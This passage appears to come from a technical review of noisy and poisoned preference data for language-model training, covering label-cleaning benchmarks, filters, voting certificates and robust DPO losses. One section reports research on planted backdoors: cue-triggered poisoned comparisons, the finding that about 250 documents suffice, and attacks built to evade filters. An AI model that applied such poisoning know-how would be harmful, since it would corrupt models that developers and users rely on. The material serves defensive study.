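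Unlike confident learning, this method uses models that have already trained on the labels they are checking. It works for scattered errors because they contradict the pattern in the rest of the data. In version (c) of the example dataset, every wrong label favours the longer answer, so the errors are part of the pattern. If the reward models learn to prefer length, the 3,000 comparisons in which the rater chose the shorter answer will have the lowest gaps, and all of those labels are correct. Deleting the 2,000 comparisons with the lowest gaps would therefore raise the noise rate from 20% to 25%.

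Reward models trained on other data cannot learn this dataset's errors, although they may share errors of their own. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had eight public reward models vote on which response was better in each Anthropic-HH comparison. No model agreed with the label for 7% of comparisons, and only one to three did for another 19%, so most of the models disagreed with about a quarter of all labels. In one comparison where no model agreed with the label, a user had asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The response labelled better suggested asking the dog, and the other suggested a bed and toys.

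Three members of the research lab relabelled 160 comparisons, 40 from each of four levels of agreement. Both they and the whole committee opposed the original label in at most 40 of these. In 64% of those cases, the original label was plainly wrong. In another 18%, both responses were harmful, wrong or irrelevant, and in the remaining 18%, the choice depended on taste or on how a reader weighs different qualities. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which describes a separate cleaning of the same dataset, also reports toxic text and pairs that people could hardly tell apart.

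The third detector uses a single language model as a judge. The model scores both responses from 1 to 10, and the developer flags the comparison if the response labelled worse gets the higher score. This is easy to set up, and running GPT-4o over all of Anthropic-HH costs about $350. But there are no other judges to offset the model's biases.

### Thirteen methods on four datasets

Yeh and Li tested these detectors in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. The judge is GPT-4o, and the reward gap uses eight models. The committee has six public reward models and is tested with two rules, one that flags a label when all six oppose it and one that flags it when at least four do. Counting each rule separately gives four detectors, and each has a version that removes the flagged comparisons and a version that flips their labels, for a total of eight methods.

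The other five do not try to judge which response is better. Two keep only 6,000 prompts, chosen for complexity or variety. The remaining three use a measure called instruction-following difficulty, which is low when the prompt makes a response much easier for a language model to predict. One of these removes comparisons whose preferred response scores very low or above 1, where a score of 1 means the prompt does not help. The other two subtract the score of the response labelled worse from the score of the response labelled better, then remove the comparisons with the lowest results or flip their labels.

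The four datasets were Anthropic-HH (160,800 training comparisons), UltraFeedback (54,825, labelled by GPT-4), PKU-SafeRLHF (72,996, mostly about harmful requests, labelled by people and AI together) and HelpSteer2 (8,677, labelled by crowd workers). For each version of each dataset, Yeh and Li first trained Llama 3 8B to imitate the responses labelled better, then trained it with DPO for one pass through the comparisons. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers to test prompts. Its scale is arbitrary, so the averages below are comparable only within a column.

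| Method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Single judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Single judge, flip | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Reward gap, flip | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Unanimous vote, flip | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
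| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, flip | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Keep complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |
| Keep varied prompts | 6.77 | 3.91 | 7.17 | 6.68 |
| Difficulty, remove | 3.97 | 3.84 | 6.24 | 5.83 |
| Difficulty difference, remove | 5.82 | 3.99 | 7.11 | 6.75 |
| Difficulty difference, flip | 5.33 | 4.07 | 5.23 | 5.50 |

Removal by majority vote performed best on all four datasets, but 30 of the 52 cleaning results were lower than the result without cleaning.

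Yeh and Li credit the committee's success to the variety of its members. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge must still pick one and has about an even chance of keeping the comparison, while a committee splits and is more likely to remove it. This explanation doesn't fit the voting rule, which requires at least four of six votes for removal. If the votes were coin tosses, that would happen only 34% of the time. A more likely reason is that the committee consisted of specialised reward models near the top of a public ranking, and voting cancelled some of their individual errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model might also be a better judge.

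### Why removing usually beats flipping

Removing flagged comparisons gave a higher reward than flipping their labels in 16 of the 20 pairings in the table. The gap was widest for the majority vote on PKU-SafeRLHF, where removal raised the reward to 8.48 and flipping cut it to 3.18.

Flipping every label that the detector (a judge or committee) disagrees with replaces the raters' labels with the detector's, except where a committee's vote is tied. The dataset then has the same errors as the detector. Removing those comparisons instead keeps only the ones on which rater and detector agree. If their errors are independent, both are rarely wrong about the same comparison, so few wrong labels remain.

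Flipping flagged labels and removing flagged comparisons give different results on version (a) of the example dataset, which has 2,000 random errors in 10,000 comparisons. Suppose the detector is also wrong 20% of the time. It flags 1,600 of the 2,000 wrong labels and 1,600 of the 8,000 correct ones. Flipping corrects 1,600 labels and makes another 1,600 wrong, so the noise rate stays at 20%. Removal leaves 6,800 comparisons with 400 wrong labels, a noise rate of about 6%.

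Some comparisons have no correct label. Yeh and Li looked at 50 comparisons from HelpSteer2 that the majority vote had flagged, and many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. The responses to such prompts are usually generic or invented, and flipping the label doesn't improve them. A mistaken flip may also do harm twice in this setup, because the first stage of training already imitates whichever response is labelled better.

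Flipping can still work if the detector is nearly always right about the labels it flags. Wang and colleagues improved their reward models by flipping the 20% of labels with the lowest reward gaps, where GPT-4 disagreed most with the raters. In PrefCleanBench, flipping did better than removal on Anthropic-HH when the votes were unanimous. Yeh and colleagues had earlier combined the two methods. They flipped labels that their whole committee opposed and removed harmlessness comparisons in which only one to three members agreed with the label. GPT-4o judged the resulting model at least as good as one trained on the original data for 77 of 100 prompts.

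### How much to remove

With some methods, the developer must decide how many comparisons to remove. Yeh and Li tried removing 10, 20, 30 and 40% by reward gap and by difficulty difference, and concluded that 20 to 30% was about best. The experiment with tenths of the data may explain why. Reward models learned the wrong thing from the lowest 20% of comparisons and almost nothing from the next 20%, so removing the second group does little harm. Removing more than the lowest 40% discards useful labels.

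The best percentage varied widely, though. For the reward gap, the percentage that gave the highest average reward was 30% on Anthropic-HH, 10% on UltraFeedback, 20% on PKU-SafeRLHF and 40% on HelpSteer2. On UltraFeedback, even the best setting did worse than no cleaning. Yeh and Li also picked the percentages in the table above after seeing the results, which makes these methods look better compared with the majority vote, which has no percentage to choose.

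### Other training objectives and other models

Yeh and Li repeated the experiment with seven alternatives to DPO, using only the majority vote with removal and the method that keeps complex prompts. Majority-vote removal raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of objective and dataset. The two exceptions were KTO on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the reward fell from 3.83 to 3.37, and CPO on HelpSteer2, where it fell from 6.92 to 4.31.

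One of the alternatives, rDPO, is a robust learner whose loss assumes that a fixed share of labels is wrong. Cleaning the data first still improved its results on all four datasets, raising its reward on Anthropic-HH from 4.24 to 5.39, which suggests that the loss does not handle all the noise by itself. But plain DPO scored 6.00 on Anthropic-HH without any cleaning, and on all four datasets it did better on uncleaned data than rDPO did on cleaned data. This is not a fair comparison of the two losses, since the benchmark lists a single set of training settings for all objectives and rDPO may have needed different ones. Still, the results show that a robust loss does not guarantee a better model, and that the choice of objective can matter as much as cleaning.

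The benefit also depended on the dataset. With four other base models, none larger than Llama 3 8B, majority-vote removal raised the reward every time on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but only three times out of eight on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. The first two datasets contain many requests for harmful content, and both responses to such requests are often bad. The other two may have had fewer comparisons worth removing.

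### How strong the evidence is

Nobody knows which labels in these four datasets are wrong, so Yeh and Li could not measure how many errors each method found or how many correct labels it removed. They measured only whether the trained model improved, and they judged improvement with tools similar to those that did the cleaning. Majority-vote removal, for example, keeps the comparisons on which most of a committee of reward models agree with the label. A policy trained on those comparisons learns to produce responses that the committee scores highly, and another reward model that scores responses similarly will also score them highly, whether or not people would.

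Yeh and Li rescored the results with two more reward models, and majority-vote removal still did best in most cases. However, one of the two has the same developer and design as a member of the committee. Its scores on UltraFeedback were highest with no cleaning.

GPT-4o was also used both to clean the data and to judge the trained models. On 200 test prompts per dataset, it compared each model trained on cleaned data with the one trained on uncleaned data, and the benchmark reports how often the former won or tied. GPT-4o showed no obvious bias towards its own cleaning. When the comparisons it flagged were removed, it rated the resulting model at least as good as the one trained on uncleaned data only 49% of the time on Anthropic-HH and 47% on HelpSteer2. Yeh and Li also checked GPT-4o's judgements against human ones on 50 Anthropic-HH prompts and found high agreement.

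But the two measures often conflict. Flipping labels by majority vote halved the reward on PKU-SafeRLHF, yet GPT-4o rated the resulting model at least as good as one trained on the uncleaned data on 55% of prompts. The figure was 70.5% for CPO on HelpSteer2, where the reward fell by more than a third. Ties count in favour of cleaning, so an unchanged model would score above 50%. With 200 prompts, the margin of error is 6 or 7 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between methods.

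One result suggests that training was unstable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing only the comparisons that the committee unanimously opposed cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, but removing all those that a majority opposed, including the unanimous ones, raised it to 8.48. Wrong labels alone seem unlikely to explain this. Training on several other versions of the dataset also gave rewards near 3.2, so the policy may have settled into one of two quite different ways of answering harmful requests. Repeated training runs would help show whether that was chance, but the benchmark gives no error bars.

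PrefCleanBench also doesn't test removing comparisons at random. Northcutt and colleagues included that control when they cleaned ImageNet, and found that removing flagged images gave better accuracy than removing the same number at random in nearly all their experiments. The control matters more for PrefCleanBench because a smaller dataset also means fewer training steps, which leaves the policy closer to its starting point. Keeping only 6,000 complex prompts, which discards over 95% of Anthropic-HH without checking any labels, raised the reward from 6.00 to 6.72, more than half of the gain from the majority vote.

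## Defending against deliberately planted data

Checking labels against a model's predictions does little for version (d) of the example dataset, because nothing else among the 10,000 comparisons contradicts the 50 planted ones. The 50 also all push the model the same way, while honest mistakes mostly push in different directions. Their labels may even be correct, in which case relabelling does nothing. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "clean label" for attacks in which a person would agree with the label on every altered example.

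*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) lists defences that check or repair the finished model, as well as data cleaning and robust learners. The cleaning methods are mostly filters that look for unusual examples. One robust learner trains models on separate parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote, which gives it a mathematical guarantee.

### Two filters

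The simplest filter measures how far each example lies from the centre of its class:

1. Describe every example by a list of numbers, its features.
2. Average the features of all examples with the same label to get the class centre.
3. Measure each example's distance from the centre of its class.
4. Discard the farthest few percent of each class and train on the rest.

This works if the planted examples lie farther out than nearly all the clean ones and are too few to pull the centre towards themselves.

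Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a filter that looks at direction as well as distance:

1. Train a network on all the data, including whatever an attacker planted.
2. Take the examples with one label, read their features from a late layer of the network, and subtract the class average.
3. Find the direction in which these centred features vary most. In the language of linear algebra, this is the top singular vector.
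4. Score each example by how far it lies along that direction, squared.
5. Remove the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of planted examples the developer expects.
6. Repeat for every label, then train a new network from scratch.

Suppose a class has 900 clean images and 100 planted ones, each with 100 features. Each feature of a clean image is independently +1 or −1. The planted images have a value of 8 on the first feature and 0 on the others. The class average is then 0.8 on the first feature and about zero on the rest. A clean image is about 10 units from that average, because its 100 small deviations add up, while a planted image is only 7.2 units away. The distance filter would discard clean images first. If the planted images had a value of 12 on the first feature, they would be 10.8 units from the average, farther than any clean image, and the filter would catch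 them.

The spectral filter already succeeds at 8. The first feature has a variance of 6.7, compared with 0.9 for each of the others, so it is the top direction. Planted images score 7.2², or about 52, and no clean image scores above 3.3. Removing the 150 highest-scoring images eliminates all 100 planted images and 50 clean ones.

Tran and colleagues proved that this kind of separation is guaranteed if the squared distance between the averages of the two groups is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the planted share of the class and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. In the example, this threshold is 6/0.1, or 60, and the actual squared distance is 64. If only 0.5% of the examples were planted, as in version (d), the threshold would be 1,200. Planted images at 8 would add only about 0.3 to the variance on the first feature, so they would be hidden if clean images naturally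 varied a little more on another feature.

The filter needs a trained network because training amplifies the cue. The network learns to use a cue that reliably predicts the label, so images with the cue end up far from the others in the network's later layers. In the raw pixels, the signal was too weak to detect.

Tran and colleagues tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 250 or 500 planted images in one class of 5,000. Before filtering, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 74% and 99.9% of test images containing the cue, while accuracy on ordinary images stayed at about 92%. After filtering and retraining, the rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's in all 16 of the main tests, and in nine of them the filter had removed every planted image. Even in the worst case, where 57 of 250 planted images remained, the rate fell from 74% to 2%. However, the method also discards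 many clean images. With 250 planted images, it removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, so at least 3,500 of the 3,750 discarded images are clean.

Comparisons are harder to filter this way because they don't fall into natural classes. A request for a recipe and a question about tax law have little in common, even if the first response is better in both. The spectral filter can still work on a varied class, as it did when Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets. But cats and dogs are much more alike than the prompts in a preference dataset.

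### Attackers who expect a filter

Both filters flag examples that are unusual on their own, but planted examples do damage through their combined effect, so an attacker who expects a filter can use examples that each look ordinary.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested five filters, including the distance filter and one that drops examples a model fits badly, which resembles the margin-based detectors for comparisons. The filters stopped every earlier attack the paper tried. But with 3% planted data, attacks designed to evade the filters raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a film review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

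These were linear classifiers, which are much simpler than language models, and the attacker knew the clean data, the test set and the training procedure, which is more than real attackers usually know. Still, the experiment shows that a filter's record against old attacks is a poor guide to its performance against new ones. Koh and colleagues also found that stronger regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data, can make the model more vulnerable. Regularization reduces the influence of any single example, but the planted examples act as a group.

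A year after the spectral filter was published, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested whether it could find 100 planted images among 800. For most pairs of classes it found none, even though the researchers specified which class to search, apparently because the planted images were not separated from the clean ones in the network's features.

Filters for text have done little better. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), researchers mixed 100 planted examples into 5,040 ordinary mathematics examples and tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a language-model judge. They set the detectors to flag 2% of the data, roughly the true share. Most configurations found no planted examples, and the best one missed more than half. *TraceGuard* (2026), a paper on image-caption data, describes the same weakness in newer filters, which use increasingly capable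 models but still judge each example separately.

### How little planted data is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that large datasets may not protect against planted data, because attackers may need a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed percentage of the data. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 planted documents in the training data. The larger models received more clean text, up to 260 billion tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

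At every model size, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor, but 100 were not. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the effect.

The backdoor was crude, since it only made the model produce gibberish when the cue appeared. The experiment also concerned pretraining, when a model learns from general text, rather than training on feedback. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on planted examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a cue, the number of planted examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. In another experiment, a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German weakened when training continued on clean data.

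If an attacker needs the same 250 examples however large the dataset is, the spectral filter's guarantee becomes harder to meet as the dataset grows. Ten times as much clean data cuts the planted share to a tenth, which makes the squared distance required by Tran and colleagues' guarantee ten times as large.

The number of planted examples is not decisive in every attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that their attack's success depended on the share of the data that was planted, but it survived all 11 data-level defences they tried, including spectral filters.

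### Planted comparisons

The main evidence on preference data comes from *PoisonBench*, in which Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained 22 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters with DPO on data containing planted comparisons. In one test, planted comparisons made up 3% of the Anthropic-HH data and were meant to make the model mention a company, a politician or a political topic when a cue appeared. The increase in the share of responses that did so, averaged over four targets, ranged from under 1% for Yi-1.5 9B to over 81% for Qwen-1.5 14B. Without the cue, most models behaved almost exactly like models trained on clean data, so ordinary testing would have missed the problem.

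Larger models were not reliably more resistant. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the attack's success rate was 8% for the smallest model, 78% at 14 billion parameters and 54% at 32 billion. In the Yi-1.5 family, the larger model was slightly more resistant. Results also varied with the target. Llama 3 8B mentioned Donald Trump in 86% more of its responses when the cue appeared, but Tesla in only 6% more.

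In a second test, planted data made up 5% of UltraFeedback and was meant to make responses worse in one respect after the cue. Clean models scored about 41 to 65 on a reward model's scale, and every model lost at least 21 points when the target was helpfulness. Yi-1.5 9B, which had barely reacted to the first attack, lost 49 points, so resistance to one attack is little evidence of resistance to another. Honesty and truthfulness were harder to damage.

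Three percent of Anthropic-HH is about 4,800 comparisons, far more than the 250 documents in the pretraining experiment. The effect grew steadily with the share of planted data. For Llama 3 8B, each extra percentage point roughly quadrupled the mentions of Tesla. But Fu and colleagues never changed the size of the dataset, so their results cannot separate the effect of the share of planted comparisons from the effect of their number.

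They also compared five training objectives on Llama 2 7B. With DPO, the attack lowered helpfulness and harmlessness scores by an average of 30 points when the cue appeared. With rDPO, the robust loss that assumes a fixed share of labels are wrong, the drop was 29 points. That assumption fits random errors better than a group of comparisons that all share one cue. The drops with SimPO and SLiC-HF, two other alternatives, were also within 3 points of DPO's. IPO, which is less prone to overfitting, had the smallest drop, at 23 points, but its behaviour without the cue also changed the most.

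One filter appeared to work well. Keeping only the tenth of the data that scored highest for instruction following reduced the loss of helpfulness from 48 points to 8 on Llama 3 8B, and from 50 to 6 on Qwen-1.5 14B. However, the test did not include a comparison with a random tenth of the data, which would also have contained about a tenth of the planted comparisons and allowed a tenth of the training. The attack was also not designed to get past this filter. Using a separate model to screen the finished responses for unsafe content made almost no difference, probably because an unhelpful answer is not necessarily unsafe.

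Retraining the poisoned models removed the backdoor almost completely, but one version required knowing the cue and the other required having the planted examples. A developer with that information could have deleted the planted data before training.

In the first test, the same kind of planted data was usually more effective when models learned to imitate example responses than when they learned from comparisons. For Phi-2, a small model, the attack's success rate was 4% with comparisons and 86% with imitation. Developers often train a model to imitate the preferred responses in a preference dataset before they train it on the comparisons. If they filter the data only between these two stages, the model may already have learned from planted responses.

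### Voting among models trained on separate data

A developer can also limit the damage without finding the planted examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into k separate parts and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding one example never moves another. The models then vote on each new input, and the most common answer becomes the prediction.

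An added example affects only one part, so it can change only one model and therefore one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning answer to the runner-up, which reduces the gap between them by two. If the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, then r planted examples cannot change the result as long as

n₁ − n₂ > 2r

If the gap is exactly 2r, the result is a tie and depends on the rule for breaking ties.

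Suppose 50 models vote on an image, with 34 votes for "cat", 13 for "dog" and 3 for "frog". Ten planted examples could at worst change the count to 24 for "cat" and 23 for "dog", so "cat" would still win. Eleven could make "dog" win by 24 to 23. The vote's certificate, the proven bound on how many planted examples it can withstand, is therefore ten. Altering an existing example counts as two planted examples, because it removes one example and adds another, possibly in a different part of the data.

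The guarantee covers any planted content, including examples that look normal and carry correct labels. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that it also covers backdoors. If the top answer leads by enough votes on an input containing the backdoor's cue, the models would have given the same answer without the planted data, though that answer can still be wrong.

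The drawback is that each model is trained on little data. Levine and Feizi measured accuracy for several values of k. The last column of the table gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test images are still both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | Number of models | Accuracy | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST (digits) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
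| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 1,000 | 44.5% | none |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The method works well on handwritten digits, which can be learned from a few dozen examples. On CIFAR-10, 50 models reached 70% accuracy, compared with about 92% for the ordinary networks in Tran and colleagues' tests, but tolerated nine changes among 50,000 images. Using more models allows a larger gap in principle, but if each is too poorly trained, their predictions differ and the gap shrinks. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) somewhat increases the number of tolerated examples by training several models on each example, following a fixed pattern.

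For version (d), the gap between the two responses must be at least 101 votes to withstand 50 added comparisons. If a developer trained 200 reward models on 50 comparisons each, the winning response would need at least 151 votes. Few comparisons would reach that threshold, since closely trained human raters agree with each other only about three quarters of the time.

The results are much better if an attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi let every model learn general features from all the images without labels, then train on the labels in its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, this version reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and tolerated 392 changed labels. A pretrained language model provides a similar head start, since it needs relatively few comparisons to learn a preference. But the guarantee would then depend on clean pretraining data, and Souly and colleagues planted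 their 250 documents in that data.

### Certificates for language models and rewards

Voting on written responses is more complicated than voting on classes, because changing one word affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, let the models vote on each token. They distinguish stability, which guarantees that planted data cannot change the output at all, from validity, which guarantees that the data cannot produce a particular harmful output. Validity is often what a developer cares about.

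Suppose 20 models vote on the next word, with 13 votes for "You", 4 for "To" and 3 for "A". Four planted examples could move at most four votes from "You" to "To", and "You" would still win 9 to 8, so the vote tolerates four planted examples for stability. It tolerates six for validity, because a harmful word that no model chose could take at most six votes from "You", which would still have seven.

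For DPO on Anthropic-HH, with the data divided among 20 models, the certificates guaranteed stability for up to eight tokens. Certificates for models trained to imitate examples were considerably stronger. Even a unanimous vote among 20 models can tolerate only nine planted examples, far fewer than the thousands in PoisonBench.

Voting gave more protection in practice than the certificates imply. In tests with backdoor attacks, it reduced the success rate from 40–48% to below 6%. One possible reason is that each model sees only a fraction of the planted examples. If a backdoor requires a certain number of examples, as Souly and colleagues found, dividing the data can leave every model below that number. This would not help if the backdoor requires only a certain share of the data. The main drawback is that all the models must run for every token. Training only part of each model reduces this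 computation but weakens the guarantee.

Other recent certificates apply to training on preferences or rewards, though in simpler settings:

- Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, bound how far DPO can drift from the policy it would have learned from clean data if an attacker reverses at most K labels and the developer trims or down-weights the comparisons that could do most harm. The proof covers policies built from a weighted sum of fixed features, and assumes that training stays close to the starting policy.
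- Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider an attacker who watches the model change and adapts, as someone could when a company keeps updating a model on user feedback. They worked out the bounds only for estimating an average and for linear classifiers.
- *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers learning from a fixed record of actions and rewards. It gives a lower bound on the total reward that a policy can expect after poisoning, as well as certificates for individual actions.

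Some problems are also harder to attack than others, whatever the learner does. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) gives an exact test for this in linear Markov decision processes, a simplified model of step-by-step decisions in which rewards depend linearly on known features. In some of these problems, an attacker can steer the learner with a little reward tampering. In others, the tampering required grows in proportion to the length of training, even against an ordinary learning algorithm. Developers can't yet run such a test on a language model, whose rewards come from a learned model rather than a short list of known features.

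## Loss functions that tolerate wrong labels

Voting among many models reduces accuracy and takes more computing time. Another kind of robust learner needs less computation because it trains one model on all the comparisons and changes only the loss. The developer doesn't have to find the wrong labels, and the new loss usually requires only a small change to the code.

### Why the logistic loss is fragile

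Under the logistic loss, each comparison pushes its own margin m up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m), the size of the loss's slope, so the labels that most contradict the model push hardest. If 20% of the labels in a group of similar comparisons are wrong, the lead of the truly better response therefore stops growing at log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. At a lead of 3, for example, the right labels push it up with a force of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 and the wrong ones push it down with 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19, so the lead shrinks.

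This shrinkage keeps the order right, so it would do little harm by itself, but all comparisons share the model's parameters. If the model is too small to fit every comparison, minimising the logistic loss makes it less accurate on ordinary comparisons in order to reduce the large penalties from a few wrong labels. A model large enough to fit every comparison memorises the wrong labels if training continues for long enough.

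### Symmetric losses

A loss ℓ is symmetric if ℓ(m) + ℓ(−m) equals a constant K at every margin m. The sigmoid loss, ℓ(m) = 1/(1 + e^m), is symmetric because this sum is always 1. The logistic loss L is not, since L(m) + L(−m) is 1.39 at a margin of 0 and 3.10 at a margin of 3.

Suppose every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. If m is the margin that a comparison would have with its correct label, its average loss is

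(1 − ε)ℓ(m) + εℓ(−m)
= (1 − ε)ℓ(m) + ε(K − ℓ(m))
= (1 − 2ε)ℓ(m) + εK

The same rule applies to the risk, which is the average loss over all comparisons, so the noisy risk is (1 − 2ε) times the clean risk, plus a constant. If ε is below one half, the model with the lowest risk on noisy labels also has the lowest risk on clean ones. The developer doesn't need to know ε. However, the result holds for averages over unlimited data, and a large model can still memorise a finite dataset.

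Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, describe two ways for a loss to meet this condition. The sigmoid loss flattens at both ends, with a slope of 0.25 at a margin of 0 but only 0.05 at 3 or −3, so a label that strongly contradicts the model's prediction has little effect on training. This limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model also learns slowly from correct labels on comparisons it gets badly wrong, and it may never fit them. The unhinged loss, 1 − m, has the same slope everywhere. A correct label therefore has the same effect however large the margin already is, so wrong labels never outweigh the correct ones, but the loss has no minimum.

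A convex loss can be symmetric only if it is a straight line. Symmetry means that ℓ(m) = K − ℓ(−m). If ℓ(m) is convex (it never curves downwards), then K − ℓ(−m) is concave. Since the two are equal, ℓ is both convex and concave, so it must be a straight line. Lemire Paquin and colleagues extend this result to any number of classes, as long as the loss treats all classes alike.

In image classification, a loss that tolerates wrong labels can train poorly even on correct ones. Hu and Ma (2026), in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning*, compared many losses on the CIFAR-10 photos. With correct labels, cross-entropy, which is the logistic loss for more than two classes, reached 90% test accuracy, and a symmetric version of it reached 75%. With 40% random errors, cross-entropy fell to 58% and the symmetric version only to about 70%. Adding a term that pushes down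 the probabilities of the other classes largely solved the training problem, giving 92% on correct labels and 87% at 40% noise. The advantage over cross-entropy was much smaller when the wrong labels named a similar class, with the combined loss scoring 78% and cross-entropy 74% at the highest rate of such errors.

Slow training should be less of a problem when the data are comparisons between two responses. A classifier with 100 classes gives each class a probability of about 1% when training starts, so the slope of mean absolute error, the many-class counterpart of the sigmoid loss, is only about 0.01. With two responses, the probability starts at 50%. In DPO, the policy is identical to the starting model when training begins, so every margin is exactly zero, which is where the sigmoid loss is steepest.

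A more important drawback for preferences is that the sigmoid loss doesn't reflect how evenly raters are divided. When raters split 60 to 40, the average logistic loss is lowest when the preferred response's reward leads by 0.4. The average sigmoid loss keeps falling as that lead grows, so the model learns the same thing as if all the raters had agreed. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* that symmetric losses recover the order of responses but not the size of the rewards. They also prove that the right order is enough to improve on the starting policy, though not necessarily to reach the best possible one.

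### Label smoothing

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed conservative DPO (cDPO) in 2023. It uses label smoothing, which treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε:

(1 − ε)L(m) + εL(−m)

Training now pushes a comparison's margin m up with a force of 1/(1 + e^m) − ε. This force reaches zero at m = log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.39 for ε = 0.2, and beyond that point training pushes the margin back down. Memorising a wrong label can therefore raise its margin only to that point, whereas ordinary DPO sets no limit.

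With 20% noise, the ordinary logistic loss also stops at a lead of 1.39, because smoothing applies to each comparison the average effect that noise has on a group. On noisy data, the effects of smoothing and noise combine. If 80% of the labels in a group are right, cDPO acts as though only 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% were, and its best lead falls to log(0.68/0.32), or 0.75. So cDPO makes the model more cautious about all comparisons, which helps mainly against memorisation, but it doesn't undo the noise.

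### Noise correction

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, subtract the second term instead of adding it. Their robust DPO (rDPO) adapts a 2013 method for classifiers, and its loss is

[(1 − ε)L(m) − εL(−m)] / (1 − 2ε)

Take a comparison with a true margin of 1 and a noise rate of 0.2. The ordinary losses are L(1) = 0.313 and L(−1) = 1.313. If the label is right, the corrected loss is

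(0.8 × 0.313 − 0.2 × 1.313) / 0.6 = −0.020

If the label is wrong, the margin that enters the formula is −1, and the corrected loss is

(0.8 × 1.313 − 0.2 × 0.313) / 0.6 = 1.647

Labels are right 80% of the time and wrong 20% of the time, so the average is 0.8 × (−0.020) + 0.2 × 1.647 = 0.313, exactly the loss on clean data. This holds at any margin m because the terms containing L(−m) cancel in the average, leaving [(1 − ε)² − ε²]L(m)/(1 − 2ε), which equals L(m) since (1 − ε)² − ε² = 1 − 2ε. The derivation doesn't depend on the form of L, so the same correction works for other losses and for training a reward model.

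The correction is right only on average, and individual values vary widely. The losses for a right and a wrong label differ by m/(1 − 2ε), so the variance is ε(1 − ε)m²/(1 − 2ε)². With a margin m of 1, the variance is 0.44 at a noise rate ε of 20%, 6 at 40% and about 25 at 45%. For a simplified class of policies, Chowdhury and colleagues calculate that rDPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO on clean data to guarantee the same quality, or about 2.8 times as many at 20% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

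The corrected loss also has no lower bound. The ordinary logistic loss never falls below zero, but at large margins the corrected loss is close to −εm/(1 − 2ε), or −m/3 for ε = 0.2. Normally, wrong labels on similar comparisons limit the margin, because raising it increases the loss on those labels. A large model that memorises each comparison separately doesn't face this limit, so it can keep lowering its loss by raising the margin, even on comparisons with wrong labels.

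The table below gives the force with which one comparison pushes its margin up, for ε = 0.2. Negative numbers push it down.

| Loss | Margin 3 | Margin 0 | Margin −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | −0.15 | 0.30 | 0.75 |
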